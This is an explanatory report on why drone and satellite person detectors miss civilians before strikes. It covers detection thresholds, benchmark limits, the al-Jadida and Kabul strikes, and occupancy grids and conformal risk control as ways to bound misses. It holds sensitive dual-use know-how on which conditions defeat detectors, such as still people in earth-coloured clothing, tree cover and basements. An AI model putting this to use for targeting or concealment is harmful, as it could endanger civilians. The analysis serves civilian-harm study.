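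A building with a cool roof may still be occupied. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so ten people in a house produce about 1 kilowatt. Midday sun can deliver close to 100 kilowatts to a roof of 100 square metres, which masks any warmth from the people below. A thermal camera can still record someone through an open door or window, some thin plastic sheeting lets part of the radiation through, and a person leaning against the side of a tent may leave a warm patch.

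Outdoors, a thermal camera can detect a person only if they are warmer or cooler than the background. On a hot afternoon the ground can be as warm as human skin, which makes a person hard to distinguish from it. Thick cloud blocks both thermal and ordinary cameras unless the aircraft can fly below it.

People are easier to detect under trees than under roofs because leaves have gaps. The best result comes from a method that combines thermal images from many points along a flight path, which blurs out the leaves and keeps the ground sharp. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports that a drone using this method found 38 of 42 people hidden in forests, with one false alert. It flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of about 1 metre per second, and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. The people also had to keep still and be warmer than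 their surroundings.

*Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) combines colour images in a similar way. In three of its test scenes, the method did not uncover everyone, and the published scores cover only people who were at least partly revealed. This is a fair test of the detector that searched the finished images, but the scores overstate how many people in the forest the whole system would find, because those who stayed hidden do not count as misses.

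Person detectors that rely on ordinary cameras can fail long before a scene is completely dark. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on daylight rescue photographs darkened to about 4.5% of their original light, equivalent to a dim dusk. The detectors found nobody. In 300 real night-time drone images, they found 2 of 759 people. A military drone would normally switch to a thermal camera at night, so these figures apply to daytime detectors run on dark video and not to night surveillance in general.

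An image's appearance is also a poor guide to how badly a detector will do. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced contrast by almost the same amount. One detector found 39% of people through the smoke but only 6% through the dust.

Aerial sensors also miss people because they watch a place only some of the time. Most satellites that photograph the ground pass over a place at about the same local time each day, often in the morning. A month of such images could show pupils in a school yard every weekday but never the families who sleep in the classrooms. Drones can stay longer, but they often have several sites to watch. If a drone films a house for 10 minutes in every hour and a family takes about a minute to walk in, the chance that the drone records them is about one in six. If it misses them and they stay inside, its later footage will show only a quiet house.

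### The confidence threshold

A person detector gives each possible person in an image a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator or developer sets a threshold, and the system reports only what scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system omit real people with low scores, who tend to appear small, blurred or partly hidden.

The earlier example had 60 people at a site, of whom 12 were indoors. Suppose the 45 reports came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might give these results:

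| Threshold | People found | False alarms | People missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0 | 36 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 43 | 2 | 17 | 96% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 46 | 23 | 14 | 67% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 48 | 432 | 12 | 10% | 80% |

At the lowest threshold the system finds everyone outdoors, along with 432 bushes, bins and shadows. No threshold finds the 12 people indoors.

The right detection threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) tests detectors for a device that warns visually impaired pedestrians of obstacles. A false alarm makes the device vibrate needlessly, but a miss can let the user walk into one, so recall is the measure that matters. The same reasoning applies to searching for civilians before an attack, so a system tuned to find targets with few false alarms may have a threshold that is much too high.

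Lowering the threshold, however, gives operators more false alarms to check. The best arrangement in one of Venkat and Anjali's tests produced 0.64 false detections per image. At two images a second, that is about 77 a minute, although many would be the same rock detected again. Thresholds that they had set at one location also produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended number of false alarms at new locations. An operator who gets too many false alarms has a reason to raise the threshold.

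To save bandwidth, a drone can run a detector on board and transmit only the parts of the image that seem to contain something. An analyst on the ground cannot find a person in a part that was not sent. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) finds that, when the threshold for sending a part was 0.25, more tiny objects were lost in unsent parts than in any other way. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 reduced these losses, but it used more bandwidth and lost more objects to image compression.

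### How many people detectors find

Many researchers test detectors on VisDrone, a collection of drone images taken over 14 Chinese cities from heights of 30 to 100 metres. *DroneScan-YOLO* (Bellec, 2026) reports that 68% of the objects in the collection are small, occupying less than 32 by 32 pixels.

Many detectors shrink an image to 640 pixels across before searching it, which reduces the 22-by-12-pixel adult in the 4K image to about 4 by 2 pixels. With images of this size, the detector in Jung's *Attention from Above* (2026) found 77% of cars but only 39% of pedestrians. It found 28% of "people", the VisDrone category for those who are not standing or walking.

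Bellec doubled the image width to 1,280 pixels and gave the network an extra part for detecting very small objects. The share of pedestrians it missed fell from 62% to 37%. He also trained the new system for twice as long as the old one, so the extra detail may not explain the whole gain.

Venkat and Anjali's own video shows the effect of shrinking more directly. A drone filmed a person in red walking along a gravel path from 117 metres up. When the detector searched the whole image at 640 pixels, the walker was among its 16 best detections in 2% of the frames. At 1,280 pixels the figure rose to 89%. Searching the full-resolution image piece by piece raised it to 92% but took 24 times as much computation. When the drone was only 9 metres up, however, the piece-by-piece search scored just 4%. A reviewer should not assume that a detector that works at one height will work at another.

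| Test | People to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Jung: city images at 640 pixels | Pedestrians | 39% |
| Jung: city images at 640 pixels | People not standing or walking | 28% |
| Bellec: city images at 1,280 pixels | Pedestrians | 63% |
| Venkat and Anjali: mountain search photographs from new locations | Volunteers in search exercises | 45–53% |
| Venkat and Anjali: thermal images | People outdoors | 55% |
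| Venkat and Anjali: video from 60 to 117 m | One still person in earth-coloured clothes | 0–7.5% of frames |

The last row is the most worrying, because civilians hiding from an attack are likely to keep still. When the same person wore a bright vest, they were among the best detections in up to 95% of frames from 60 metres and 100% from 90 metres. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one person at one site, and height, pose and tree cover changed along with the clothes. But when the person wore earth colours, the result was poor in every clip from 60 metres upwards.

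Partial cover also causes detectors to miss people. *GateTrace* (2026) uses video of crowds, not aerial images, and counts people as they cross a line. Three tracking systems recorded 206 to 208 of 210 crossings by people who were clearly visible, but only 70 to 84 of 180 by people who were mostly hidden. Precision, the share of recorded crossings that were correct, still stayed above 90%.

Most of these are small models designed for cheap computers, and military systems probably have better cameras and larger networks. But larger networks do not remove the problem of height. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in a simulated city at heights of 5 to 150 metres. Accuracy generally fell as the camera rose.

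Benchmark scores may also be too high. Frames from the same flight look almost alike, so a detector trained on some of them can more easily find people in the rest. When Venkat and Anjali kept whole recordings out of the training data, the recall of their small detector fell from 33% to 12%. They also report that Manzini and Murphy tested a detector that had found 84% of people in a benchmark of mountain photographs. On 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

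The larger problem is that benchmark teams usually count the people present by looking at the images, so people the images don't show, such as a family in a cellar, are not counted as misses. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* discarded objects that were more than 80% hidden. A published recall of 60% therefore means that the detector found 60% of the people a careful human could see in the image, and those visible people may be a small share of the people at the site.

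### Whether detectors miss children more often

The best evidence on how often detectors miss children comes from street cameras, not aircraft. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors for self-driving cars on images with labels for 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. At night, they missed 63% of the children and 38% of the adults. These were fairly easy cases, because all the labelled pedestrians were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them.

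Better detectors did not close the relative gap in miss rates between children and adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. Li and colleagues suggest this is because children fill fewer pixels and detectors generally do badly with small objects.

If they are right, drones probably also miss children more often than adults, since children look smaller from above too. But the 20-point difference was not measured on aerial images. The gap might be narrower from directly overhead, where an adult's extra height hardly shows, or it might be wider because each person covers far fewer pixels.

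### What "nobody seen" is worth

A search that finds nobody is some evidence that a site is empty. How much depends on three numbers:

- p is the chance, before the search, that someone is present.
- c is the chance that a person who is present would be in view.
- d is the chance that the system detects a person who is in view.

The system detects a person who is present with probability cd, and misses them with probability 1 − cd. If it never reports a person at an empty site, then:

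chance that someone is present after no detection = p(1 − cd) ÷ (1 − pcd)

If p = 0.6, then 600 of 1,000 sites are occupied and 400 are empty. Suppose c = 0.3, because most people are under roofs. A person is then in view at 180 of the occupied sites, and with d = 0.9 the system detects 162 of them. Of the 838 sites with no detection, 438 are occupied, so the chance that someone is present has fallen only from 60% to 438 / 838, or 52%.

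If c is 0.95 instead, as it might be in an open field, the system detects people at 513 of the 600 occupied sites. Of the 487 sites with no detection, 87 (18%) are occupied, but the screen for a site with no detection looks the same at either value of c.

| Chance of being in view (c) | Chance of detection if in view (d) | Chance that someone is present after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 56% |
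| 0.3 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 7% |

When most people are under roofs, even a perfect detector lowers the figure only to 51%. Benchmarks measure d, and a developer can improve it. c depends on the site, the angle and the time of day, and someone has to estimate it for each search. The formula treats the occupants as one person. A group in the open is easier to detect than one person, because the system needs to find only one of them, but the sensor can't see people in a basement, however many there are.

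If ten searches were independent, with c = 0.3 and d = 0.9, the chance of missing a person every time would be 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. The chance that someone was present after ten empty searches would then fall to 6%.

But ten looks from the same angle are not independent. A person under a roof during the first look is still under it during the tenth. The repeated looks help only with people who are in view, so the chance of missing someone every time is:

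(1 − c) + c(1 − d)¹⁰

This comes to almost exactly 0.7, and the chance that someone is present is still 51%. A reviewer who treated the ten looks as separate evidence would put that chance at 6%. Even 51% is slightly too low, because a detector that misses a still person in brown clothes in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

Another check is more useful if it could detect civilians the earlier ones missed. Watching the other side of the building, watching in the evening when people come home, or phoning someone who lives nearby would each be more useful than another hour of the same video.

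### The al-Jadida strike

At 8:24 a.m. on 17 March 2017, a US-led coalition aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district of west Mosul. Iraqi soldiers had asked for the strike because two Islamic State snipers were firing at them from the second floor. The officer who approved the strike expected the bomb to affect only that floor, but the building collapsed on the people sheltering in its lower floors.

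*Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) reports that Islamic State fighters had forced families out of their homes and that a well-known neighbour had invited them into his. Between 101 and 137 people had taken shelter there. The Iraqi soldiers had held the same front line for three days with a direct view of the house, but neither they nor the coalition's surveillance saw civilians enter or use it.

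The soldiers watched the building for three days, but from one front line, so any entrance they could not see on the first day was probably still out of sight on the third. Islamic State had also knocked holes in the walls between houses so that its fighters could move unseen. Families could have used the same holes, although Isler does not suggest that they did. Once people were in the basement, watching for longer from the same place would not have revealed them.

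Isler's published summary does not mention any gap in the overhead video, but he told reporters that bad weather on that day and the days before had reduced surveillance from the air, according to Stars and Stripes. In The New Arab's *US Mosul airstrike 'killed at least 105 Iraqi civilians'*, US officials said the weather had kept drones from filming the area for two days. The summary's statement that coalition assets "did not observe the civilians" would be true whether drones had watched the doors for two days or filmed only cloud. If they filmed only cloud, c is close to zero for the drones, and the lack of a sighting from the air is almost no evidence of who was in the house.

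Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted that civilians were there. The officer had no report of them, but coalition surveillance had seen fighters evicting families in the district, and those families had to go somewhere. Survivors and witnesses quoted by Stars and Stripes said the house was the strongest building in the neighbourhood. There had been no drone video for two days, so the officer had reason to treat the house as unchecked. WLRN (2017) reported that rights groups accused the coalition of not taking adequate precautions.

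The US inquiry counted 105 civilian deaths, 101 in the house and 4 next door. Another 36 people may have been in the building, but investigators could not establish what happened to them. A US military file published by Airwars (2022) records a toll of 61 from the Iraqi military, at least 137 bodies reported by civil defence workers at the scene, and local claims that at their highest ran from 230 to 520. If all 36 died, the inquiry's total would be 141, close to the civil defence figure. The highest claims may include deaths in other buildings, since they cover the neighbourhood over two days, while the inquiry examined a single strike.

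The cause of the collapse is also in dispute. Isler's team found residues of explosives that the bomb did not contain, and a crater at the opposite end of the building from where the bomb had struck. They concluded that the bomb had set off Islamic State explosives with more than four times its own explosive weight. Residents told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Rudaw, that there had been no snipers or explosives in the house. The residues and the crater are good evidence for a second explosion, and a neighbour might not have known what fighters had hidden upstairs, but the military was investigating its own strike.

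One of those residents, Ahmed Abdul Karim, had been sheltering across the street. He said the children were in the basement and the women were in the garden. According to the inquiry, everyone sheltering there was indoors. If Abdul Karim was right, the women were outdoors, and a drone could have recorded them in clear weather.

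## Watching until impact: the August 2021 Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Bad weather had limited what drones could film at al-Jadida, but in Kabul several drones filmed the target until the missile hit, and at least one recorded a child.

US forces were leaving Afghanistan after 20 years of war. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla. Zemari Ahmadi, the driver of the Corolla that US forces struck, worked for Nutrition and Education International (NEI), an aid group based in California.

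### Eight hours on the car

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, gave a timeline in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). The right-hand column of the table draws on two New York Times articles, *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) and *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023).

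| Time | What the military saw | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops at a compound linked to ISIS-K, and its occupants receive a bag | Ahmadi is picking up his boss's laptop |
| 9:35 a.m. | Three men enter a building in another compound | They are arriving at NEI's office |
| 2:00–3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot with what analysts take to be explosives | They are loading containers of water |
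| 4:11–4:39 p.m. | The car drops off its passengers | Ahmadi is taking colleagues home |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a walled courtyard about 3 kilometres from the airport | Ahmadi is arriving home |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hits the car | |

McKenzie stressed that "this was not a rushed strike", since the team had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the briefing he said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. These statements can both be true, because the team spent most of that time watching the car and only the last few minutes watching the house. The times he gave imply that the team watched the courtyard for about two minutes. *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle in Kabul* (Coren, Hollingsworth and Sidhu, 2021) reports a US official's figure of up to four or five minutes, which is at most about 1% of the eight hours.

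McKenzie's briefing, the published summary of the later Air Force inquiry and Khan's account of Central Command's file all describe people interpreting video and intelligence reports, and none mentions software that detected people or objects. Much of the record is still secret, so software may have played some part, but these accounts don't support calling the strike an AI failure.

### The last two and a half minutes

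In January 2022 the military released about 25 minutes of silent video from two drones, after The New York Times sued for it. The newspaper had asked for about eight hours. Outsiders can therefore study the courtyard but not most of the journey that made analysts suspicious. The table combines Savage and colleagues' timings with details from a CNN report by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*.

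| Time before the explosion | Event |
|---|---|
| About 150 seconds | A blurry, shorter figure in white appears beside a taller one in black |
| About 70 seconds | A laser range finder appears briefly on the video |
| About 30 seconds | The range finder returns and stays on |
| About 21 seconds | One drone's picture shakes, probably because it has launched the missile |
| A few seconds | The CIA warns that civilians are probably present |

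Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, said that evidence of a child was visible about two minutes before launch. This fits the video, in which the shorter figure appears 129 seconds (150 − 21) before launch. Anyone who noticed the figure when it appeared had that long to stop the launch.

### How the compound came to look clear of civilians

The strike cell, the team running the attack, reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside. At least ten people were there, so its recall was at most 20%. According to Coren and colleagues, the driver had got out and a child was parking the car, so the "adult male" inside may have been a child.

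Three different failures produced this picture:

- Analysts misidentified Ahmadi as an attacker.
- Some people in the compound were out of view, and others were hard to distinguish on the video.
- A camera recorded a child, and nobody in the strike cell noticed.

The misidentification seems to have started with the choice of the wrong building in what may have been the right neighbourhood. According to Janes, Said told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound but that analysts had wrongly tied it to a particular house and car. Rockets did hit the airport the next day, and Khan reports that they came from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun. McKenzie cited the rockets as evidence that the compound belonged to ISIS-K, but The New York Times found that it was the home of NEI's director.

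Watching for longer then made the error worse, because analysts took the careful loading of a package as a sign of explosives and a winding route as an attempt to avoid surveillance. According to Airwars (2023), the US-led coalition had made a similar error in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016, when it observed a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there were armed, and killed at least seven civilians.

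By the time Ahmadi reached home, analysts were treating the people around him as accomplices. One official told investigators he had judged them part of the plot largely because someone shut the gate behind the car and someone was running in the courtyard. Relatives say children rushed out to greet Ahmadi. The official may therefore have mistaken a child's greeting for part of an attack, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether the running figure was a child.

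The view into the compound was also poor. Trees and a courtyard overhang "limited visibility angles", according to the Central Command file quoted by Airwars. It was hard to judge anyone's height from overhead, and the camera with the better angle had the lower resolution. Relatives said some of the children were in rooms beside the courtyard, hidden from the cameras, when the missile fatally wounded them.

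The strike team took precautions. It waited until the car had stopped and set the missile to explode inside it, and it expected the courtyard walls to shield pedestrians. These steps made sense for protecting people in the street, where the video shows children walking, but they did much less to protect a family inside the walls.

Even after the other two errors, noticing the child could have corrected the assessment, because it would have shown that the place was probably a home and that more people might be under cover. Nobody noticed, so the report still listed two adult men, both of whom the cell considered part of the threat. A commander who received that report had no reported civilians to weigh against the attack.

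### What the inquiries found

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of his classified report. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He made three recommendations for strikes in cities when time is short:

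- Introduce procedures that reduce the risk of confirmation bias.
- Share more information about the overall situation during an operation.
- Review how strike cells check for civilians before an attack.

*'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) quotes Said telling reporters that the evidence of a child was "100% not obvious" and that "you have to be looking for it". He added that he'd had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had hours. The video is blurry, which supports his account, and it would be unfair to judge the analysts by what is visible on a paused frame. But if people could see the child only by looking for one, the strike cell needed someone assigned to look for children.

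Central Command had finished its own investigation a week and a half after the strike. Khan obtained 66 partly redacted pages of it through another lawsuit. They show that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes. Two to three hours after the strike, an officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan that a frame-by-frame review had concluded that three children were dead.

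Later that day, Central Command said publicly that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. An update several hours later said the strike might have caused some, but did not mention the three children. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". Said found no sign that officials had twisted information. Khan's account makes that finding harder to accept, but it does not show that the people who wrote the statements knew what the two commanders knew.

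The CIA warning is the best evidence that someone could recognise the children in real time. Three sources told Lillis and colleagues that it came after the launch, seconds before impact. Khan later confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children, possibly in the car. The Central Command pages mention a drone outside military control, but not what it observed. The CIA may have had a better angle or a sharper picture, so its warning does not prove that the military's analysts could have spotted the children on their own screens. It is unclear whether the military had told the CIA it was about to fire.

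Critics objected to the inspector general's conclusions as well as to the strike. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Steven Kwon, NEI's president, asked how there could have been a mistake if nobody had acted wrongly. Said had a partial answer, describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). His explanation is plausible, but it makes correcting the process more important, and critics doubted that the military would do so. CIVIC (2021) argued that investigations in five countries had already found the same problems. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* asked why the military had not adopted basic safeguards such as red-teaming long before.

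CIVIC also wanted the military to publish Said's report, as it had published its inquiry into al-Jadida. The request is reasonable because, without the report, outsiders cannot tell which screens the analysts were watching or whether anyone had been assigned to look for civilians.

### What a second reviewer could have changed

After the shorter figure appeared, an analyst assigned only to look for civilians would have had 129 seconds to notice it, raise the alarm and persuade the commander to wait. The frame-by-frame review took more than 50 times as long, so the analyst probably could not have proved that a child was there.

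But delaying the strike did not require proof. The analyst could have said in perhaps 15 seconds that one figure looked short, that the others' heights were unclear and that the overhang hid part of the courtyard. Even an analyst who missed the short figure could have pointed out that the car had just entered a residential courtyard and that the team had watched the courtyard for only a minute or two.

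A second reviewer's warning would also have had to reach the commander quickly. The analysts overseeing the operation were in Qatar, according to The Washington Times, while Lambert says the commander who made the decision was in Kabul. The CIA's warning about children arrived after the launch, too late to be of use. A second reviewer would have needed a direct line to the commander and an agreed rule that a doubt about civilians meant holding fire until someone had resolved it.

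Equipment might have mattered too. Airwars reports that in the 2015 Ramadi case, where a "heavy object" turned out to be a small person, reviewers recognised the mistake when they watched the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television. A second analyst in Kabul's strike cell might also have missed the child if they had watched the same blurry feed on a screen like the first analyst's.

The two-minute limit was somewhat flexible. One person interviewed for the Central Command investigation said new intelligence had indicated that the airport attack would be delayed until the next day. Personnel still worried that they could lose the car, and McKenzie feared that it could reach the airport within moments. If it had carried a bomb, waiting could have led to many deaths. But the car was parked, and at least two drones were filming it. Waiting ten minutes would have given the team several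 times as long to watch the courtyard, and perhaps time to move a drone to a better angle.

It is hard to say whether this would have saved anyone. A commander who believed a bomb was about to leave for the airport might have accepted the risk to a child. He might also have waited and struck the car on the road, which would probably have spared the children at the house but still killed Ahmadi. A reviewer who looks only for civilians around a target does not correct a mistake about the target itself. To correct it, someone would have had to ask during the eight hours who owned the car and what the buildings were.

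### What became of the recommendations

Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed Said's report, according to the NZ Herald, and the recommendations went to the commanders responsible. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that Austin also asked the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command to propose changes. Beyond Culture's *The Rationale* reports that in December 2021 the Pentagon confirmed it had approved the recommendations, and that its spokesman said he did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable.

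Strike cells had not necessarily changed their procedures after the approval. In January 2022 a Central Command spokesman told Savage and colleagues that the military still needed "a more robust process" for scrutinising intelligence in real time. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed a separate review in August 2022, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan*, but it is classified.

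The civilian-harm action plan announced the same month addressed some of Said's concerns. It called for a system to reduce confirmation bias and target misidentification, and the Pentagon told Khan that the plan drew on lessons from Kabul. In January 2023 the Pentagon was still developing the policy. The staff cuts of 2025 left the plan largely inactive.

Any of Said's recommendations that depended on the plan's staff have therefore probably lapsed. A strike cell could still assign one of its own analysts to look for civilians without a separate office. It is unclear whether any cell adopted this procedure after Kabul or still followed it in 2026.

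## Whether a machine can report what it has not seen

A second analyst in Kabul could have pointed out that an overhang hid part of the courtyard. Given the drone's position and the shape of the buildings, software could have raised the same warning, but it could not have shown who was under the overhang. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for AI models that describe images. Nobody can certify a report from the model's outputs alone, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs.

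To learn anything about missed people, an operator therefore needs something besides the list of detections, such as a model of what the camera can see, an assumption about how many people are likely to be there, labelled images, or a second detector.

### Marking the ground a camera has seen

A drone can log its position and where its camera is pointing. With that log and a terrain model that includes buildings, software can check whether anything blocks the line of sight from the camera to each patch of ground. For each patch, it can store the time of the last clear view and the width of ground that one pixel covered.

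Robots use a similar map called an occupancy grid. *Occupancy Grids* (2013) explains that the grid divides space into cells, in two or three dimensions, and that each cell holds an estimate of its state. In the usual version, described in *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024), 0 means free, 1 means occupied and 0.5 means unknown. If every cell starts at 0.5 and changes only when a sensor measures it, a place that no sensor has measured stays marked as unknown, not empty. A person detector's output does not distinguish between unmeasured and empty places.

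A single probability of occupancy per cell can't always distinguish an unmeasured cell from one with conflicting readings. If a sensor is right 80% of the time, one "free" reading lowers a cell from 0.5 to 0.2, and one "occupied" reading then raises it back to 0.5, the same value as an unmeasured cell. *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* (2022) therefore keeps unmeasured cells separate from cells with inconclusive measurements. It also describes a traditional robot path-planning method that treats all unmeasured cells as free. Unlike a slow robot, a missile can't stop if one of those cells turns out to be occupied.

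*Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024) also labels unknown cells by cause. A cell may be outside the sensor's field of view, inside it but without a reading, or behind an object. These labels are useful because the remedies differ. An operator can point the camera at a place outside the view, but needs a different angle to see behind a wall.

A map of a site with buildings also needs a layer for each floor. Suppose a 50-by-50-metre site contains a 20-by-20-metre building with two floors and a basement. If cells are 1 metre across, there are 2,100 cells of open ground and 400 under the roof. A drone sees 1,900 of the open cells and the whole roof.

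| Map | Cells where people could be | Cells marked as seen | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with the roof counted as ground | 2,500 | 2,300 | 92% |
| One layer for each floor and the basement | 3,300 | 1,900 | 58% |

Both maps use the same video. The flat one hides the fact that the drone has seen none of the rooms.

Even a layered map can be wrong about what the camera recorded. If an awning is newer than the terrain model, the software will mark the ground beneath it as seen. An error of half a degree in the camera's direction moves the view by about 26 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres, enough to mark the wrong courtyard. A map based only on geometry, with no check of the images, could also have marked the house at al-Jadida as watched on days when the drones filmed only cloud.

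The detector may still miss someone in a cell that the camera covered. The grid can show where a search took place, but not how reliably the detector found the people there.

### Estimating how many people nobody has detected

Some tracking software keeps a running estimate of the number of objects it has not yet found. A tracking filter combines successive sensor readings to follow moving objects. One type, the Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter, has two parts. The multi-Bernoulli part covers objects that a sensor has detected at least once and gives each a probability of existing. The Poisson part covers objects that no sensor has detected, as *Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) explains.

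Boström-Rost, Axehill and Hendeby (2021), in *PMBM filter with partially grid-based birth model with applications in sensor management*, store the Poisson part as a grid with an expected number of undetected objects in each cell. If people do not move between cells, the filter repeats two calculations:

before a look = new arrivals + (number left after the last look × share who stay)

after a look = number before the look × (1 − d)

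Here d is the chance that the sensor detects a person in the cell. Where no sensor covers the cell, d is 0, so the second calculation changes nothing. When a sensor detects someone, the filter moves that person to its other part.

Suppose an average of 0.1 people arrive in a street each minute, and 2% of those present leave. If nobody watches the street, the expected number of people there settles at 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. A drone then searches the street once with d = 0.9 and flies away.

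| Time since the search | Expected undetected people in the street |
|---|---|
| Just after | 0.5 |
| 10 minutes | 1.3 |
| 1 hour | 3.7 |
| 3 hours | 4.9 |

The search loses most of its value within a few hours, and the filter calculates how fast. For a basement with the same arrivals and departures, the figure would stay at 5 no matter how long the drone circled overhead, because d is 0.

Software can also use these figures to decide where to look next. *Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* proposes steering a sensor to minimise the expected number of undetected targets. Boström-Rost and colleagues simulated two moving sensors that each saw a 400-metre square of an area about 2 kilometres wide, with new targets expected from the right-hand edge. Both sensors patrolled that edge until a target appeared, then one followed it while the other kept searching. The sensors missed fewer targets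 with the grid than with a smoother version of the same density.

This rule has a drawback in a search for civilians. It sends a camera where looking will reduce the total, and looking at a roof never reduces it. The basement would keep its high figure, and a person would have to notice that and ask someone who knows the house.

*Poisson multi-Bernoulli conjugate prior for multiple extended object filtering* (2016) also tested such a filter in an experiment with real laser range data. The filter followed objects while something hid them and marked areas where undetected objects might be. The paper mentions cameras on aircraft as another possible use.

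But the estimate depends on the arrival rate and on d, and somebody has to supply both. If an operator enters d = 0.9 for a whole building, one look at the roof cuts the estimated number of undetected people in the basement from 5 to 0.5. *Robust Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter with Unknown Detection Probability* (2019) proposes a filter that does not need d in advance, but such a filter presumably needs some detections to estimate it, and the sensor gets none from a basement. The arrival rate can be just as wrong. The Hawija planners were unaware of the displaced people nearby and would probably have entered a rate close to zero, so the filter would have reported almost nobody undetected.

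The expected number also may not show how large the risk is. A figure of 0.5 could mean an even chance that one person is present, or a 5% chance that a family of ten is. The Poisson model assumes that people are present independently of one another, so it poorly describes a family sheltering together.

### Setting a limit on misses

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a detector's confidence threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method. For a person detector, it works like this:

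1. Collect n images of the kind the detector will search, and label every person in them.
2. For each possible threshold, work out the share of people missed in each image, and average these shares. Call the average R.
3. Use the highest threshold for which (n × R + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than the limit.

The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the next image. With 99 labelled images and a limit of 10%, R can be at most 9.1%. With eight images or fewer, no threshold can satisfy a 10% limit, because 1 ÷ (n + 1) is more than 10%.

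The invented site had 60 people, 48 outdoors and 12 indoors. At a threshold of 0.50 the detector missed 5 of the 48 outdoors, or 10.4%, and at 0.20 it missed 2, or 4.2%. If these were also its averages over 99 labelled images, the method would reject 0.50 and accept 0.20. But at 0.20 the detector would still miss 14 of the 60 people, or 23%, including all 12 indoors. The method does not count those 12 because the labels cover only people visible in the images.

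When its assumptions hold, the method keeps the average miss rate just under the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87% for the pixels of growths in images of the gut, and 9.96% for the kinds of object in everyday photographs. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to object detectors and treats unreported objects as misses. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls how often an alarm for a whole image fails to go off, which is closer to asking whether anyone is at a site at all.

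The guarantee is an average over many images. It allows the detector to find everyone at nine sites and nobody at the tenth.

It also requires the new image to be like a random draw from the same pool as the labelled ones. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show what can happen otherwise. They set a miss limit of 20% for a detector on road images:

- A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.
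- Thresholds set on night images brought the rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.
- In a second collection, a threshold set on all kinds of bad weather together missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind kept the rate at about 19% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

The separate thresholds work only if the system knows the weather, and the camera-based software that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog. They also found that the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even at its lowest threshold, so no setting can guarantee a miss rate below that share.

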